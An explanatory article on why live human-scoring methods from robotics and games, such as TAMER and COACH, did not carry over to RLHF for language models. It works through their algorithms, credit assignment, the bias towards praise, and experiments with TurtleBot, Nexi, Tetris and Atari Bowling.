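# Why live human-scoring methods from robotics and games did not carry over to large language models

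## The claim and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Normally an engineer writes the rule that produces the number. For many tasks, such as summarising a letter well, nobody knows how to write that rule, so researchers have used human judgement instead. They have done so in two quite different ways, one developed with robots and simple games, the other used to help train today's chatbots.

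In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, tasks that included following a pink ball. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot's program chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. One of the researchers watched the robot and scored its behaviour +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. The learning algorithm used each score immediately, while the robot was still moving, with no separate training phase.

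In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired labellers by the hour through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms. A labeller first read two summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Then the labeller read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers sent out these pairs in large batches and retrained their models on everything collected so far before sending out more, so a labeller's judgements did not change the model while they were working. The researchers eventually released almost 65,000 comparisons.

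Both the researcher with the controller and the labeller at the website gave evaluative feedback, meaning they judged how good a behaviour was without showing what the agent should have done instead. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain that this is attractive because the trainer, the person giving the feedback, has to be able to judge the task but need not be good at performing it. The robot's trainer gave live feedback, which updates the agent as it acts. The labellers gave batched feedback, which researchers collect on the outputs of a fixed model and use later in a separate training stage.

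### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In an invented example, a robot stands in a doorway and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a ball. The robot's situation at any moment is the state. It has three possible actions: drive straight to the ball in one step, take a detour to it in two, or leave the room, which ends the attempt with no reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network.

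The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.8, driving straight gives a return of 10, the detour gives 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, and leaving gives 0.

Two value functions build on the return. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the return to expect from state s when the agent simply follows its policy, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Suppose the untrained robot leaves the room 80% of the time and picks each of the other actions 10% of the time. Then V is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.8. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

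A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. For the untrained robot, the detour has an advantage of 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. Suppose training raises the chance of driving straight to 90%, with a 10% chance of the detour. V rises to 9.8, and the advantage of the same detour drops to 8 − 9.8 = −1.8.

| Action | Q | Advantage, untrained policy | Advantage, trained policy | Optimal advantage |
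|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 10 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 6.2 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | −1.8 | −9.8 | −10 |

The last column uses the best possible policy, always driving straight, as the standard. No action can beat that policy, so the optimal advantage is never above zero. (In general Q depends on the policy too. The Q column stays fixed here only because the robot makes just one choice.) A trainer who praises the detour early on and criticizes it later is giving policy-dependent feedback, which means the response to an action changes with how well the agent has been behaving.

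Credit assignment means working out which of the robot's moves a button press was about. It is needed because people react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to the research that MacGlashan and colleagues rely on. The TurtleBot moves every 33 milliseconds, so it makes about 6 to 24 moves in that time.

### Language models and the usual RLHF sequence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. A response is the whole text the model returns to one prompt, and a comparison is a person's judgement of which of two or more responses is better. Researchers differ on whether the "action" is the token or the response. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a time step but give a reward only for the complete summary, with a discount factor of 1, so the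 reward is not reduced for coming later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call their set-up a bandit environment. In a bandit problem, each choice receives its reward at once and has no effect on later situations, as when a model responds to a prompt and the episode ends.

Between the people and the language model stands the reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how people would judge new text. It takes in a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training raises the number for the response that the labeller preferred and lowers it for the one that lost, by minimising

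−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two responses differ by 1 point, the model's prediction is that a labeller will pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time; at 2 points, about 88%. Only the gaps carry information. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so the researchers have to fix the zero point afterwards by convention.

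Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows the sequence that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, a model pretrained to predict the next token of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine responses yield 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. Finally, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to produce responses with higher predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model trained by imitation. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

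The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what the labellers saw. For a given response the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a summary that has become a thousand times more likely than it was under the starting model loses about 0.35 points. They give a second reason for the term as well, which is that it keeps the model from collapsing into a single kind of answer.

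Practitioners still use this recipe, but some now replace parts of it or add other kinds of training. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) presents the same sequence, but adds that direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics.

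### Four claims in one

The statement that the robot method did not transfer to language models combines four claims, and the two best-known live methods do not share all four of the features in question. TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns to predict the trainer's score and picks the action with the highest predicted score. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that ran on the TurtleBot. It uses the trainer's score directly as an advantage.

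| Feature | TAMER | COACH | Usual RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live trainer | Yes | Yes | No: batches |
| Scores on single actions | Yes | Yes | No: comparisons of whole responses |
| Learned model of human judgement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feedback read as an advantage | No | Yes | No |

The live trainer is the clearest example of what did not carry over. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish modern RLHF from more direct methods by the fact that the agent does not have to wait for the human, and the human does not have to be there all the time. They consider this key to making the approach practical. Still, the difference is partly one of degree. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep alternating between collecting comparisons and retraining for as long as they like. A short enough cycle would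 begin to look live. In Ouyang and colleagues' own project, though, most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

Scores on single actions also disappeared, through two changes that happened together. People judged whole responses instead of single moves, and they chose between alternatives instead of giving a number. Neither change requires the other. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rate complete responses out of seven when evaluating their models, but trained the reward model on rankings. The difficulty of scoring long texts piece by piece therefore doesn't by itself explain why comparisons replaced numerical scores.

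The learned model of human judgement did carry over. Lambert names TAMER among the first approaches similar to modern RLHF. When Knox and Stone (2008) first described the framework in *TAMER*, they pointed out that an agent with an accurate model of the trainer's scores could continue after the trainer had left. A reward model also lets training continue without a human scorer, but on a larger scale. Stiennon and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for a million episodes, about fifteen times the number of comparisons in their released dataset, and the reward model scored the summary produced in each episode. The two methods use the prediction differently, since a TAMER agent acts on it directly while RLHF makes it the target of a further round of training. Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model.

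Reading feedback as an advantage is the feature most likely to cause confusion, because PPO also uses advantages. PPO calculates them from the reward model's output and an estimate of V. In COACH, the number the trainer sends is itself the advantage, so the trainer needs some impression of how the agent usually behaves, whereas a labeller comparing two summaries does not.

Modern RLHF resembles the live scoring used in robotics and games, but it did not descend from it in a straight line. TAMER, a live-scoring method, dates from 2008, although researchers more often cite the fuller account in Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to a different source, preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human choices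 between short clips of behaviour, and Lambert treats their paper as the field's primary reference. Ziegler and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues begin their account of the method's origins with the 2017 paper, while Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to research on ranking search results. Live scoring was still an active line of research when comparisons reached language models, as COACH had appeared in 2017 and a neural-network version of TAMER in 2018.

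## TAMER: learning from live scores of single actions

In TAMER the trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent receives no other reward. Knox and Stone treat learning from this feedback as supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers to new ones. Each example is a state and an action, and the answer is the trainer's score.

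### One cycle of the algorithm

Knox and Stone write Ĥ(s, a) for the score that the agent's model predicts for action a in state s. In the 2009 version, the model multiplies a list of numbers describing the state and action by a list of adjustable weights and adds up the results. At each time step the agent does four things:

1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step. Call the total h.
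2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the score the model predicted for what the agent has just done, and shifts the weights to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state.
4. It computes the predicted score of every available action and takes the action with the highest one.

Step 2 runs only when the trainer presses a key, so silence has no effect. Knox and Stone chose this rule since a silent trainer may have looked away or stopped scoring because the agent is already good enough.

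The agent also never acts at random, whereas most reinforcement learning agents sometimes do, to find out whether an untried action is better. The trainer drives the exploration instead. Each press of the disapproval key lowers the current action's predicted score, and once another action's score is higher, the agent tries that one. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about, and Knox and Stone accept that the agent then needs another way to choose actions.

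They also suspected that feedback would be policy-dependent, with trainers raising their standards as the agent improved, so they wanted a learning method that could adapt as the feedback changed. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a case in which such feedback makes TAMER unlearn a correct behaviour.

### Spreading one press over many actions

In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can respond to each placement before the next. Many robots and games move too quickly for that. TAMER copes by assuming a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and giving each recent action a share of the press. The share, or credit, is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action:

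credit = P(time since the action ended < delay < time since the action began)

When MacGlashan and colleagues trained their TurtleBot with TAMER for comparison with COACH, they assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an action and the trainer's button press was equally likely. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so about 18 actions fell within this 600-millisecond window and shared the credit from one press. Each received 5.5% (33 / 600), and the six most recent actions received none.

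In the 2009 version, the model's prediction for the whole window is the average of its predictions for single actions, weighted by their credit. Suppose for simplicity that the model ignores the state and stores one number per action: 0.3 for driving forward and 0 for turning left. The trainer presses +1, and the window contains 12 forward moves and 6 left turns. The prediction is (12 × 0.3 + 6 × 0) / 18 = 0.2, and the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the number for driving forward rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 12/18 ≈ 0.053, and the number for turning left rises by half as much. If the trainer meant to reward only the forward moves, the turns have wrongly received credit. Separating the two takes further presses, with different mixtures of actions in the window.

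People sometimes score an action before it happens, just as they might scold a dog that is about to misbehave. A method that matches scores only to past actions will assign such a score to the wrong action. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012), Knox, Breazeal and Stone redesigned TAMER to accept scores for intended actions too. A robot could then learn to avoid a harmful act without ever performing it.

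### Why TAMER looks no further than the next score

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises its return, whereas a TAMER agent maximises only the next score, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) justify this by arguing that a trainer who scores an action has already considered where it will lead. For example, a chess teacher who nods when a pupil sacrifices a rook is approving of the position the sacrifice will lead to. If the pupil added the value of that position to the nod, they would count the same consequences twice.

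Adding up human scores can also produce absurd behaviour. Suppose a robot is one step away from a ball, and touching the ball ends the attempt. The trainer gives +5 for touching it, −1 for stepping back and +2 for stepping forward again. Stepping back and forward makes a loop with a total of +1, although the trainer scored every part of it sensibly. A robot that repeats the loop forever can expect a return of

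(−1 + 2γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.99, the loop is worth about 49. Touching the ball brings only 5, so a robot that maximises return will never touch it unless the trainer scores the touch at about 50. With γ at 0.9, the loop is worth only 4.2 and the robot finishes the task. A TAMER agent compares only the immediate scores, +5 for touching the ball and −1 for the first step of the loop, so it touches the ball at once.

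MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had called this the positive circuits problem and traced it to trainers' tendency to praise more than they criticise. The more generous the scores, the more likely some loop has a positive total.

### How much trainers praise, and what it does

People who train TAMER agents have a strong habit of giving more praise than criticism. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) went back to the records of 46 trainers. Of these, 27 had trained agents for Tetris and 19 for Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. For 45 of the 46, the positive scores added up to more than the negative ones, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts of both. The 45 included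 eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines per game.

To test how this affects an agent that adds up scores, Knox and Stone took models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' scores and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise them. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. However, the trainers had given their scores to ordinary TAMER agents, and might have scored differently if they had seen the car repeating the same movements.

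A further experiment addressed that objection. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, while the robot maximised the discounted sum of their predicted scores. The researchers assigned each trainer one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, and the difference from 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 but not at 0.7. Of the 42 trainers with usable sessions, 35 gave scores that added up to a positive total around at least one loop. Trainers adapted somewhat. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism than praise, so the bias depends partly on how the agent responds.

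The drawback of considering only the next score is that the trainer has to convey the right move in every situation and cannot simply reward arrival at the goal. Knox and Stone found that they could avoid the loops in the same grid by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal, so that it could keep earning praise after finishing. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 then did about as well as those that considered only the next score, and what they learned was more general. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 still reached the goal, and none with a factor below 0.9 did.

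This remedy depended on the grid being tiny, so that the program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between moves. When Knox and Stone switched to a planning method that mostly updates nearby situations and is better suited to large problems, the robots did much worse.

Recent evidence on the bias from a physical robot is more limited. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to score recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy and putting it in its place. Each person scored two successes and two failures by the robot with a deliberately cute face, and the same number with a plainer one. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one. Half the clips showed failures, so the overall tilt towards praise fits the earlier findings. The difference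 between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and no robot was learning from the scores.

Eggers and colleagues also tried randomly turning some praise into criticism when a trainer seems too generous. In three trials in a simple simulated world, this correction helped when two-thirds of the feedback was positive. But the method uses a programmed reward to determine whether a trainer is too generous, and TAMER is meant for tasks that have none.

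### Tetris, Mountain Car and a robot called Nexi

Nine people trained Tetris agents for the 2009 paper, and at least a quarter of them could not program. The instructions that Knox and Stone gave them allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real experiment. Each trainer practised on two agents before training the one that counted. By its third game, the average agent was clearing about 66 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game itself:

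| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any other method in the table, but several of the others eventually performed much better. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further.

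The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. The car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so they spread each press over about three actions. Nineteen people trained agents in runs of 20 attempts. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and were comparable to it after that. Agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

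In the 2013 case study, Knox and colleagues moved TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The model received only the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around the room. The first author, who was the only trainer, taught the robot five separate behaviours by changing what earned approval:

| Behaviour | Minutes of active training | Minutes in total |
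|---|---|---|
| Go to the object | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep a conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Turn from side to side unless the object is in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Move as if the object repels the robot from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The times come from successful sessions, and the study has no baseline. Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the trainer and the robot had different information about where the object was. The robot located the object through a set of cameras, and when the object left their range, the program kept using its last known position. The trainer, who could see where the object really was, then gave scores that made no sense for the position the program was using. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the next four behaviours succeeded in consecutive sessions. They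 had also given each action a fixed length of 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, because the robot was slow to start moving and presses were being applied to the wrong action.

### Deep TAMER

The early TAMER agents worked from short descriptions of the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the screen of a video game. The game was Atari Bowling, in which the player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. It has four possible actions and ran at about 20 frames per second.

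A network trained from scratch would need far more feedback than one person can give. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of it in advance, without human feedback, to compress the 51,200 pixel values of two successive frames into 100 numbers. They also stored all the feedback, roughly 1,000 button presses in a 15-minute session, and reused each press many times.

Deep TAMER also handles delay differently. The original TAMER trains the weighted average of its predictions in the window to match the score from a press, whereas Deep TAMER moves the prediction for each action in the window towards the full score. Warnell and colleagues extended the window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the press, so each press applies to about 76 frames. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were scoring. When the researchers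 tried a distribution concentrated on shorter delays with eight trainers, the agents did worse.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and those of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same screen images, and their agents failed to learn a useful policy. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also failed in 15 minutes. Such methods normally train for much longer, but published systems that had trained for days still scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

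Bowling suits a human trainer unusually well. The game awards points rarely, so a program has difficulty learning from the score alone, but a person can tell a good throw from a bad one within seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling because human training sessions were hard to obtain in large numbers.

### The conditions TAMER relies on

TAMER's reason for ignoring later scores is that the trainer has already judged an action's consequences, so the trainer has to see those consequences soon after the action. Knox and Stone left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work. Deep TAMER worked with a delay of four seconds, but each score then applied to dozens of frames.

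The method also needs one attentive person who knows what behaviour they want. Each agent in these experiments had its own trainer, and the model predicted that person's scores. Nexi could learn five behaviours because the trainer had one in mind at a time. If two people with different aims scored the same agent, the model would drift towards an average of their scores, which might lead the agent to a behaviour neither wanted.

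Learning has to be quick because the trainer must be present throughout. Except for Nexi's first behaviour, the training described here took minutes. It worked because the models were small or because, as in Deep TAMER, much of the learning happened before the trainer arrived.

Finally, the agent must predict a score for every available action before it acts. Mountain Car has three actions, Nexi and Bowling have four, and in Tetris the actions are the places where a piece can land. A program that has to choose the best of all possible texts cannot score every option.

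## COACH: treating human feedback as an advantage

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. Other researchers had noticed people giving less feedback as training went on, which lent this some support, but tired trainers would also give less feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to test whether people score the same action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving, and they built COACH on the result.

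### The virtual-dog study

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included treats and praise on one side, scolding and a mild electric shock on the other, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

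Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it was alright for everyone. The researchers had programmed every walk in advance, so the slider had no effect on the dog. They compared the feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step in all three groups.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback on the test step | Median |
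|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback after two bad walks differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue cannot explain this, since everyone had watched the same number of walks. People judged the step partly by what the dog had done before, and a single fixed score for each action can't represent that.

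MacGlashan and colleagues go further and propose the advantage as a model of human feedback. This model fits the first group, because the alright step improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, but it fits the second group poorly. A dog that always takes the same step does as well as its own average, so the step has an advantage of about zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. Participants were also no harsher on the dog that had become worse, although its step had a negative advantage.

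The optimal advantage, which uses the best possible policy as the standard, would explain the negative scores in the second and third groups. But it would be just as negative in the first group, where the average score was positive. Perhaps participants used both standards at once. Those in the second group may also have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of criticism. The experiment shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but not that it equals the advantage.

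### Praise that turns into criticism

The detour in the doorway example went from a positive advantage to a negative one as the robot improved. Three actions with Q values of 0, 5 and 10 illustrate when the sign changes. If the agent chooses the best action with probability p and the worst otherwise, V is 10p and the advantage of the middle action is 5 − 10p. That advantage falls from +5 when the agent always takes the worst action to −5 when it always takes the best, and changes sign at p = 0.5.

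The best action's advantage is 10 − 10p, so it shrinks from 10 to 0 as the agent learns. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would praise the right action enthusiastically at first and eventually stop praising it.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three strategies that professional animal trainers use deliberately: reducing praise as good behaviour becomes normal, matching the size of the feedback to the size of the improvement, and rewarding partial improvements that they will later criticise. Feedback equal to the advantage does all three. Reducing praise saves the trainer effort and removes the need to announce when training is over. Rewarding partial improvements teaches the agent which direction to go in while it looks for the best action, which may take a long time to find.

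### Deriving the update

COACH belongs to a family of algorithms that follow the policy gradient, meaning they adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that increases the expected return fastest. A standard theorem gives that direction as

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make action a more likely. Actions with a high Q value therefore have more influence on how θ changes.

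A robot cannot try every action in every state to work out this sum. It has to estimate it from the actions it takes. Since it takes action a with probability π(a | s), common actions would count too often, and the algorithm corrects for this by dividing by the same probability. By a basic rule of calculus,

∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s)

COACH then puts the trainer's feedback f in the place of Q. With a step size of α, the change to the parameters is

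Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Suppose a policy has one adjustable preference for each of three actions, and the softmax function converts these preferences into probabilities. Each action starts at 33.3%. With a step size of 0.1, feedback of +1 raises the chosen action's probability to 35.6%, while −1 lowers it to 31.1%.

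A COACH agent only needs the probability it assigned to the action it took. It doesn't have to predict the trainer's score for every alternative, as a TAMER agent does. This removes one obstacle to applying the method to language models, which can calculate the probability of any text they produce.

### When the update converges

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) does not change the average update. V(s) is the same for every action, and the action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The V(s) terms cancel. MacGlashan and colleagues can therefore state the condition for convergence quite loosely. On average, the feedback has to satisfy

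E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) is any quantity that does not depend on the action. The advantage is one case. If the condition holds, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

The loose condition makes the dog results less damaging than they first appear, because only the differences between actions' scores matter. A trainer who took 18 points off the score of every action in a situation would still satisfy it. (Asking the trainer to compare two actions in the same situation would remove such a constant.) The dog study tested only one action, so it could not measure differences between actions.

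COACH's weakness is that Q depends on what the agent will do next. To give exactly the right feedback, the trainer would need to know the agent's policy, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a real trainer can only estimate it by watching. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for driving towards a door, expecting it to go through, when its policy is to turn around at the threshold. The praise is then wrong, because it would only suit a robot that went on through the door.

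MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a simulated grid of 40 squares. The shortest path to the goal ran through squares the agent was supposed to avoid. A program gave the feedback in three styles, and the researchers ran each algorithm with each feedback style 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
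| +5 at the goal, −1 on squares to avoid | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, but reached reasonable behaviour when feedback also applied to earlier actions |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct action | Did poorly because it collected praise in loops | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| The exact advantage | Mostly struggled; 14% of runs were still poor after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts | Did best |

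COACH handled the widest range of feedback. In the last row, however, the program read the agent's policy and calculated the exact advantage from it, which a human trainer cannot do.

### Delay and eligibility traces

The version for robots, Real-time COACH, has to decide which of the recent moves a button press refers to. It starts from the action six steps earlier, or 0.198 seconds at one decision every 33 milliseconds, and also gives credit to the actions before that. To do this it keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of past gradients in which older ones gradually fade. At each step it makes two calculations:

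e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The action a and state s are those from six steps earlier. The decay factor λ controls how far back the credit reaches. An action's share falls by half after log(0.5) / log(λ) steps:

| Button | Decay factor λ | Steps until credit halves | Time until credit halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.45 seconds |
| +4 | 0.9999 | 6,931 | 229 seconds |

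Presses in quick succession add up, but pressing +1 four times mostly rewards what the robot did in the last second or so, while pressing +4 once rewards what it did over minutes. If the trainer pressed +4 after two minutes, the robot's first moves would still receive about 70% as much credit as its latest ones. TAMER, with its window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, had no way to reward behavior that far back.

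On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues slightly modified the update derived above. They changed the robot's preferences for actions directly, without scaling the change by the gradient of the policy, because the robot then learned what the trainer wanted faster. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) raises a related objection to this scaling, predicting that feedback will have little effect once the policy is nearly certain, which makes mistakes hard to correct.

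The three-action example shows this for habits. The preference for the chosen action changes in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability of taking that action. This factor is 0.67 when the agent takes the action a third of the time and 0.01 when it takes it 99% of the time, so a press of the criticism button changes the preference about 67 times less when the action is an established habit. Changing the preferences directly avoids the problem, but the convergence argument above relies on the policy gradient and does not automatically cover this variant.

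### The TurtleBot study

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking that the behaviour worked. Three involved only the pink ball. The robot learned to follow it, to approach it from a distance but back away when close, and to hide from it by backing away when close and turning away when far.

The trainer built the other two behaviours out of simpler ones. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top, the trainer taught it separately to approach each object and then turn away. When both were present, the robot alternated between them. For the last behaviour, driving to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder. The trainer gave a +4 on arrival, which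 reinforced the whole journey, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained the robot with TAMER, using the same camera input. It learned the three ball behaviours but not the other two. After training with the cylinder, the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course when heading towards it. The lure did not work because TAMER could not reward such a long series of actions.

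The researchers suspected that TAMER forgets because it treats each score as the correct value for an action, and they designed a test to show this. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They first used many rapid presses, which added up to a large score, to reward it for staying near the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. But after they rewarded it with a single press, a smaller score than it had received before, it drove forward.

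For example, suppose the model predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single press gives staying a score of 1, so training lowers its predicted score towards 1. If that prediction falls below 3, driving forward becomes the action with the highest predicted score. The trainer meant the press as praise, but the model had predicted a higher score. Under COACH, any positive score, however small, makes the action more likely.

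A trainer who gives less praise as the robot improves will run into this problem regularly, so it is a weakness of TAMER. The comparison as a whole is less conclusive. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise over time and varied it with the amount of improvement. COACH, unlike TAMER, was designed for that style of training. MacGlashan and colleagues also describe which behaviours the robot learned but give no performance scores.

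### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's designers had reduced its camera image by hand to a few features, such as where the ball's colour appeared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave COACH a neural network so that it could learn from raw images, and tested it in the video game Minecraft. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. As in Deep TAMER, much of the learning took place before the trainer gave any feedback. The researchers trained most of the network to compress 10,000 images from the game, then froze that part. Human feedback changed only the final layers, which had no more than 30 units each.

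Deep COACH also stores each button press with up to ten steps that led to it, and reuses it in many updates. This saves the trainer effort but fits badly with policy-dependent feedback. Suppose the trainer praises the middle action from the earlier example while the agent is still choosing the worst one. Later, when the agent usually chooses the best action, the same trainer would criticize the middle action, but the stored praise continues to reinforce it. Arumugam and colleagues adjust for the change in how likely the agent is to take the action, but this adjustment cannot turn the old praise into criticism. They noticed occasional lapses late in training, which they attribute to updates from stored feedback, and the agent almost always recovered after a few more updates.

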